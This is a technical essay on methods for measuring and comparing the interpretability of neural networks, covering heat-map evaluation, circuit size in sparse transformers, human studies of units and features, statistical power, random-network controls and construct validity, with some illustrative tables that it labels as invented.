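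Retraining solves the problem of unfamiliar inputs, but researchers then test a different network from the one that produced the heat maps. Suppose a network labels everything orange a basketball, and its heat maps correctly mark the orange pixels. If researchers replace those pixels and train a new network, it can learn to recognise the ball by its shape or lines. Accuracy hardly falls, so a correct map gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant information can hide a drop in accuracy, and they replace different proportions of the pixels to look for one. They argue that a large drop is still good evidence that the replaced pixels were informative to the original network.

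The difficulty is greater when ranking two networks. ROAR can show that network A's heat maps remove more of the information needed for the task than network B's, but not that A relied more on that information or that A's maps describe A better than B's describe B. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) mentions a study that extended ROAR to compare different networks under one fixed method, but also reports that ROAR scores have a persistent bias related to how blurry the maps are. If a method produces blurrier maps for one architecture than for another, this bias alone could make their scores differ.

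### Birds with removable parts

Another solution is to train the network on images with missing parts. For *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) generated 50,500 pictures of 50 invented bird species. Each species has its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail, and the program can draw any bird with some of these missing. They removed random parts from the birds in half of the training pictures and counted every species that matched the remaining parts as correct. During testing, they could then delete a beak without retraining the network or showing it anything unfamiliar.

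They combine three scores, each between 0 and 1:

- **Completeness:** whether the marked parts are enough to identify the species, and whether the map leaves irrelevant parts unmarked.
- **Correctness:** whether the parts with more heat are those whose removal lowers the species' score most. This is a rank correlation rescaled so that 0.5 means no relationship.
- **Contrastivity:** whether maps for two different species highlight the parts that the bird shares with each.

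Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of network and method. The table gives the average of the three scores for the methods they applied to all three standard networks. It leaves out LIME, which marks regions only as important or unimportant and so has no correctness or contrastivity score.

| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
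| Integrated Gradients, ignoring sign | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| GradCAM | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| RISE | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Gradient multiplied by input | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.57 |

VGG16 has the highest average score with all five methods. All three networks were at least 98% accurate, so accuracy does not explain its lead. ViT-B/16 is ahead of ResNet-50 with three methods and behind with two. Its lead of 0.01 with Integrated Gradients is smaller than the difference of 0.035 between two training runs of ViT-B/16. Despite its lower average, ResNet-50 has higher contrastivity than VGG16 with three of the five methods.

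BagNet, a network that classifies small patches separately and adds up the results, had the highest score, 0.90. Its heat map comes directly from this sum, so comparing it with the other networks changes the heat-map method as well as the network. Hesse and colleagues doubt that a single score is enough to compare methods, and the same caution applies to networks. The networks were also fine-tuned on cartoon birds, so the results don't directly show how well heat maps describe the same architectures when they classify photographs.

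The design would suit sound even better than pictures. A researcher could mix separate recordings of a dog, a bell and rain, include mixtures with missing sounds in the training data, and delete a sound by leaving out its recording. This removes the whole sound and nothing else, which blanking a patch of a spectrogram usually does not. The researcher could then divide the heat in each spectrogram cell among the recordings in proportion to their energy there, and do the same at each moment for networks that take raw samples. Every network would then have one importance score per sound, whatever its input format. Three sounds can be deleted in only six orders, so finding the exact limits of AOPC would take little computation.

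### Counting the connections in a circuit

Heat maps concern the input, and even a perfect one does not show what happens inside the network. Circuit size measures the inside by counting the connections in the smallest part of a network that can still do a given task.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, used it to test a new way of training language networks. Most weights in their networks are zero, so each unit connects to only a few others. After every training step, the researchers kept the largest weights and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest networks, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

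The researchers at OpenAI trained these networks on Python code and wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a piece of text that opened with a double quote should close with a double or a single one. They measured circuit size in five steps:

1. Give every node a switch. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to the channels that link the layers.
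2. Freeze each switched-off node at its average activation over the training data.
3. Train the switches to do the task well with as few nodes as possible.
4. Find the smallest set of nodes with a loss of 0.15, which is roughly what a network gets by giving the right answer a probability of 86%.
5. Count the nonzero weights between the remaining nodes, and take the geometric mean over the tasks.

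The geometric mean keeps one large circuit from dominating the result. For circuits of 10 and 1,000 connections, it is 100, while the ordinary average is 505.

Circuits in a sparse network were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense network that predicted code equally well. Removing only a task's circuit severely damaged performance on that task, so the rest of the network could not easily replace it. The circuit for closing quotes had 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quote, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies this to the end of the text.

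A second circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and cause a mistake. The complete network failed this way, as did similarly capable dense networks. Predicting a failure on new inputs is much stronger evidence for an account of a circuit than a low count. However, the researchers chose circuits that seemed simple for detailed explanation, and spent about a day on each.

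*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse networks can be explained individually, which is not true of dense networks.

### Small circuits come at a price

When Gao and colleagues made a network of fixed size sparser, its circuits shrank but its predictions got worse. Ranking networks by circuit size alone would therefore tend to favour weaker ones, so it is essential to compare networks with equal prediction error, as this study did. Widening a network without adding nonzero weights made its circuits smaller and its predictions better. But sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of similar ability, and the researchers have not managed to keep circuits simple beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

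The 16-fold difference probably overstates how much simpler the sparse circuits are. The pruning removes nodes but not individual connections, so in a dense network every possible connection between the remaining nodes counts. If 20 nodes feed into five others, a dense circuit has 100 connections between them, including any that make no difference to the task, while a sparse one might have six. Reporting the number of nodes as well, or pruning connections directly, would show how much of the gap comes from pruning only nodes.

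Any measured circuit size is also only an upper limit on the smallest possible size, because after one search finds a circuit with 50 connections, a better search might find one with 30. Gao and colleagues retuned the pruning for each network and task, which makes the comparison fairer, but they still had to remove some unnecessary nodes by hand.

A small circuit is not necessarily easy to understand either. Some nodes in the sparse circuits took part in several unrelated tasks. In another test, the researchers restricted every node in a circuit to two values, since a node that is either on or off is easier to explain. The results were noisy, but circuits were generally less impaired by this restriction when the network had more nonzero weights. By this criterion, the less sparse networks were more interpretable, although their circuits were larger.

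### Circuit size across architectures

Gao and colleagues compared sparse and dense versions of the same basic transformer, so a connection meant the same thing in both, but its meaning may differ between architectures. In a convolutional network, a 3 by 3 filter between two channels has nine weights and slides over the whole image. On a 32 by 32 grid, the filter could count as one connection, nine, or about 9,200, depending on whether the researcher counts pairs of channels, weights, or each use of a weight. A transformer has no exact equivalent of this filter. How the researcher counts connections could easily determine which network has the smaller circuit.

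A fixed target loss also makes circuit sizes hard to compare. If the target is 0.15, and before pruning network A has a loss of 0.01 on a task and network B has a loss of 0.14, A can lose much of its performance while B can lose almost none. Plotting performance against circuit size for each network would show this, but researchers would still have to decide what counts as a connection. For now, circuit size is a reasonable way to compare training methods within one architecture, but it works poorly across architectures.

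Two benchmarks for circuit research mainly rank methods rather than networks. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) uses four tasks and five networks to compare methods for finding circuits, and methods for finding where a network stores a particular variable. Sparse autoencoder features were no better than plain units for locating variables. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition built on this benchmark. It scores a method by how faithfully its circuits reproduce the network's behaviour, combined over a range of circuit sizes. Applying one method to several networks would give each network such a score, but a low score could mean that the network has no compact circuit or that the method failed to find it.

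*InterpBench* (2024) can help separate these explanations because it contains 86 small transformers whose circuits are known in advance. ACDC, which removes connections step by step, identified these circuits substantially better than a method that learns which nodes or connections to keep. Researchers could use the transformers to check whether a pruning method overestimates circuit size, and whether it does so more for some kinds of circuit than others. But each transformer performs only one simple algorithm, so a method that measures their circuits accurately could still overestimate the size of circuits in a large language network.

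## When measures disagree about which network ranks higher

Two measures can rank the same networks differently. The clearest case is in image networks, where researchers have ranked some of the same architectures both by counting concept detectors and by testing people. Bau and colleagues counted more concept detectors in ResNet and VGG than in GoogLeNet. But *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* found no network whose units people could predict better than GoogLeNet's.

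### Why concept counts and tests with people differ

The table compares these two studies with the later one in which people pointed to features and described them.

| | Bau and colleagues | *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* | Colin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Number of different concepts in a layer | How often people predict a unit's response | How well people locate or describe a feature |
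| Parts scored | All units | 84 random units | Features that matter to a prediction |
| Layers | Last convolutional layer | Random layers at all depths | Last layer |
| Effect of a wider layer | Usually raises the score | None directly | None directly |

A count and an average can rank two networks differently without either being wrong. Suppose network A has 1,000 units covering 60 concepts, and people can predict 90% of the units. Network B has 2,000 units covering 100 concepts, and people can predict 80% of them. B covers more concepts, but a random unit is more likely to be predictable in A.

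The choice of layers could also change the ranking. In the forced-choice study, the researchers picked a layer at random and then a unit from it, because picking from all units would have over-represented the wide later layers. Depth had little effect on the scores of most networks, but the later layers of the ResNet and the vision transformer trained on captions were clearly easier to interpret than their earlier ones. A comparison of last layers, like the one by Bau and colleagues, would therefore favour those two networks more than an average over all depths does.

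Width probably explains part of ResNet's lead in the concept count, since its last convolutional layer has 2,048 units and GoogLeNet's has 1,024. It can't explain the whole ranking, because VGG, with only 512 units, also ranks above GoogLeNet.

Both studies scored units, so the choice between units and features cannot explain this conflict, but it may explain another. The forced-choice study found no practically relevant difference between any of its networks, including a vision transformer trained on ImageNet and one trained on captions. Colin and colleagues found a clear advantage for a supervised transformer over CLIP when they scored autoencoder features. They cite their own earlier work, in which scoring units hid differences between networks because superposition affects some networks more than others. But their study and the forced-choice study also used different tasks, layers and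 versions of the transformers, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of scoring features.

Researchers could use existing data to investigate the original conflict. The forced-choice study released people's answers for 767 units, many of them convolutional. Running Network Dissection on those units would show whether the ones with higher IoU are also easier for people to predict. If they are, the conflict probably comes from how the studies sampled and counted units; if not, the two scores measure different properties.

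### Does supervised training really produce clearer networks?

The measures agree more about the effect of training with labels. Supervised AlexNets had more object detectors than self-supervised ones. In audio networks, supervised training reduced the share of polysemantic units in the deeper layers. The supervised ViT-B also scored higher than all four foundation models in the 2026 study with people. The agreement is only partial because the self-supervised AlexNets had many texture detectors, and two of the four foundation models were trained on captions, which are a form of supervision.

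In all three studies, the test material may have favoured the supervised networks. Wu and colleagues trained audio networks on a collection of everyday sounds and then examined the networks' units with recordings from the same collection. They repeated the experiment with music but again used one collection for both purposes, so the second experiment does not rule out this explanation. Colin and colleagues relied on ImageNet, which raises the same doubt.

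The explanation is less convincing for the AlexNets, because Broden's photographs come from other datasets and its labels include colours and textures, though most are still objects, parts and scenes. Bau and colleagues suggest that networks develop detectors for whatever their training task requires. A self-supervised network that learned to match video frames with sounds had some detectors for objects, perhaps because recognising people and cars helps predict what a scene sounds like. If so, a network's score depends on whether its training task requires the concepts on the list, and a task can require them without using labels.

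A crossed experiment could separate the effect of labels from the effect of the test material. Researchers would train three copies of one architecture, the first to name objects, the second to name scenes and the third without labels, and test each on both kinds of photograph. These scores are invented:

| Test photographs | Trained on objects | Trained on scenes | Trained without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
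| Objects | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Scenes | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.74 |

Here each supervised network leads only on photographs from its own task, so its advantage comes from the choice of test photographs. If both supervised networks also beat the third network on photographs from the other's task, that would be good evidence that labels help more generally.

### Sampling more features or asking more people

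A score based on people's answers has two sources of random error. Some units are easier than others, and people give different answers about the same unit. For *U* units with *T* responses each, the standard error (the typical distance between the measured average and the true one) is given by

SE² = σᵤ²/*U* + σₜ²/(*UT*).

Here σᵤ is the spread of the units' true scores, and σₜ is the spread of individual responses around a unit's true score. Asking more people about the same units reduces only the second term.

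Suppose units in a forced-choice test have an average true score of 80%, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Each response is either right or wrong, so σₜ is about 37 points.

| Units | People per unit | Responses | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 30 | 2,520 | 1.8 points |
| 84 | 90 | 7,560 | 1.7 points |
| 252 | 10 | 2,520 | 1.2 points |
| 2,520 | 1 | 2,520 | 0.8 points |

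Tripling the number of people per unit barely reduces the error, while spreading the original 2,520 responses over more units more than halves it. But one response gives almost no information about a particular unit. The forced-choice study collected 30 responses per unit because it was also meant to produce reliable scores for individual units.

Colin and colleagues found the same pattern by resampling pilot data on 80 units of DINOv2. Averages had a standard deviation of 0.014 when they used all the data for 30 of the units, and 0.028 when they used all 80 units but only three responses to a single image. With 60 units, the standard deviation fell to 0.006, but this overstates the precision because any 60 of the 80 will have an average close to that of the full set. The reported figures imply a standard deviation of about 0.10 between units, so 60 units would estimate the average of the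 whole network with a standard error of about 0.013.

Having people judge more features does not reduce the error from variation between training runs. If each network's score has a standard deviation of three points across retrainings, the difference between one copy of network A and one copy of network B has a standard deviation of 4.2 points. Training three copies of each would reduce it to 2.4. Bau and colleagues retrained AlexNet three times and got similar counts, but most rankings of image networks use one trained copy of each.

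### Testing every pair of networks

Nine networks make 36 pairs. If none truly differed, testing each pair at the 5% level would produce 1.8 significant differences on average. The forced-choice study used Holm's correction, which sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/36, the next with 0.05/35, and so on until one exceeds its threshold. Each p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two networks were equal.

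The correction guards against false differences but makes real ones harder to detect. With 84 units per network and a spread of 15 points, a true gap of five points would be significant about 58% of the time without a correction, but only about 15% at Holm's strictest threshold. The researchers had planned for gaps of ten points and at most five tests, so their mostly non-significant results are compatible with real differences of several points.

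### What a correlation over six networks can show

Researchers often ask whether interpretability goes with some other property, such as accuracy. They can rank the networks on both and calculate Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *d* is the difference between a network's two ranks and *n* is the number of networks. For six networks without ties, this becomes ρ = 1 − Σ*d*²/35.

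If two rankings of six networks are unrelated, all 720 possible orders are equally likely. Only 24 of them (3.3%) give a Spearman's ρ of at least 0.886 in either direction. The next lower possible value is 0.829, and 42 orders (5.8%) give a ρ at least that strong. A two-sided test at the 5% level therefore requires a ρ of 0.886 or stronger.

Colin and colleagues treat a correlation of −0.77 between plausibility and performance on image segmentation as no correlation. They also call two rankings of the click scores highly correlated at ρ = 0.714. The exact p-values are about 0.10 and 0.14, respectively, so neither correlation is significant, and the evidence is slightly stronger for the one they dismiss.

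Their correlation between plausibility and ImageNet accuracy is −0.60, with an approximate 95% interval from −0.95 to 0.4, so the true correlation could be strongly negative, zero or modestly positive. All six of their correlations with classification and segmentation are negative. Zimmermann and colleagues also found a negative correlation, about −0.5, across 835 networks using an automated score. The six results are not independent, because they come from the same networks, but they only weakly support the conclusion that interpretability and capability are unrelated. A study would need about 29 networks to detect a true correlation of −0.5 four times out of five.

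### Untrained networks as a control

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions shown. They had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reproduces the problem by running 300 sentences from film reviews through a BERT with random weights and testing whether many directions in its layers correlate with positive or negative sentiment. Some correlations were nominally significant, and a simple probe predicted the sentiment better than chance.

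Correcting for the number of tests should remove the correlations, but not necessarily the probe's success. Words such as "awful" carry sentiment before the network processes them, and random layers pass on some of that information. The proposed solution is to run the same analysis on randomised networks. For instance, if the trained network outscored 99 randomised copies, the chance of that happening by luck would be 1 in 100. For probes, the paper reports that such a test eliminates some false discoveries and greatly reduces the size of others.

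Full randomisation is one of several possible controls, each of which tests a different claim:

| Control | Claim it tests |
|---|---|
| Randomise all the weights | The score depends on training |
| Randomise one block | The score depends on what that block learned |
| Rotate the layer | The score depends on the network's own units |
| Use a partly trained copy | Later training changed the score |

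A control has to suit the measure. Rotating the layer removed most of AlexNet's concept detectors, but rotation would be useless as a control for a linear probe, because it doesn't change the probe's best possible accuracy.

The paper describes beating a randomised network as a weak test. Two trained networks will often both pass it, so a ranking has to compare how far each one is from its own randomised control.

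### Does the score measure interpretability?

Larger samples and better controls cannot fix a score that measures the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the property it is named after. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 78.2% defined what they were measuring, although almost half of those definitions were contested. About 53% presented evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

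One example is a benchmark that reuses questions from a mathematics exam taken without calculators. The exam writers chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so the results would not predict how well a network handles larger numbers. Forced-choice tests have a similar weakness when they use only the photographs that activate a unit most and least, because people find these much easier than less extreme ones.

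*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two checks that also apply to interpretability scores. Measures of the same property should agree (convergent validity) and should be distinguishable from measures of other properties (discriminant validity).

The scores from Colin and colleagues do well on the first check. Across the six networks, plausibility had a correlation of 0.84 with the click score and 0.80 with agreement between descriptions. The second check is less reassuring, because plausibility had a correlation of 0.99 with locality, which is how concentrated the heat maps were. That is higher than its correlation with either of the other interpretability scores, but six networks are too few to show whether plausibility partly measures locality.

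A score also needs a consistent interpretation. Wu and colleagues counted the adjectives in their descriptions of audio units. The count fell in the deeper layers of the supervised network AST, which they took to mean that its units had become more focused. It was lower still in the frozen version of BEATs, but there they concluded that the units were more diverse. Both explanations may be right, but if a low count can mean either, we can't use it to rank the two networks.

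### What happens when a score becomes a training target

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* suggests training networks directly for interpretability, using an automated score in place of human evaluation. This could produce networks that are easier to interpret, but it could also produce networks that only score higher. For example, a developer could raise a network's concept count by adding units trained to outline the concepts labeled in Broden and setting their outgoing weights to zero. The new units would not affect the network's outputs, so they would not help anyone understand how it works.

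The automated forced-choice score has a different weakness. It peaked early in the training of a ResNet-50, when the network probably had mostly simple detectors, so training a network to maximize the score might keep it at that stage.

DINOv3's training encourages local features, and locality is linked to interpretability. DINOv3 scored well above DINOv2 when people pointed to features, but its plausibility score was almost the same. Although the two networks differ in other ways, this suggests that locality may make features easier to point to without making them much easier to describe. Researchers who train for one score should therefore judge the result with another that was not used in training.

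### A comparison of two networks, step by step

The following example compares two image networks of the same size, A trained with labels and B trained without them. All the numbers are invented.

1. **Property.** State the claim before collecting data. Here it is that people can predict where features respond in street photographs more accurately for A than for B. Neither network has trained on these photographs.
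2. **Layer.** Choose the middle and last layers in advance, and report both.
3. **Sample.** Train three copies of each network and collect three sets of 1,000 photographs. Use each set for one copy of A and one copy of B. For each photograph, test the autoencoder feature that contributes most to a street-scene classifier trained on the layer.
4. **Baseline.** Show one person examples of the feature and ask them to click where it will respond. Ask another person to click without seeing any examples. Count a click as correct if it lands in the tenth of the photograph where the feature is most active. Repeat the test with untrained copies of both networks.
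5. **Normalisation.** Subtract the score without examples, then also divide by the room left above it.
6. **Interval.** Calculate the gap between A and B separately for each set, so that the interval reflects differences between training runs as well as between features.
7. **Second measure.** Give new people a written description of each feature and ask which of four photographs activates it most. This task does not depend on where in the photograph the feature responds.

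The last layer gives these results:

| Set | A: with examples | A: without | B: with examples | B: without | A's lead after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 25% | 57% | 20% | 9 points |
| 2 | 68% | 25% | 53% | 20% | 10 points |
| 3 | 65% | 25% | 55% | 20% | 5 points |
| Average | 68% | 25% | 55% | 20% | 8 points |

A's raw lead is 13 points, but five of those arise because its features are easier to identify without any examples, perhaps because they respond to the main object. Subtracting them leaves a lead of eight points, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 15. Dividing each network's gain over its baseline by the largest gain possible gives 0.57 for A and 0.44 for B, so A ranks higher under both corrections. Untrained copies of A and B score only three and four points above their baselines, so A's advantage was not there before training.

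A leads by two points in the middle layer, with an interval from −6 to 10. On the second measure, people choose the right photograph 58% of the time for A and 57% for B, compared with 25% for guessing. The researcher can report that people locate A's last-layer features more accurately in street photographs, but has no good evidence that those features are easier to describe or that the advantage extends to the middle layer.
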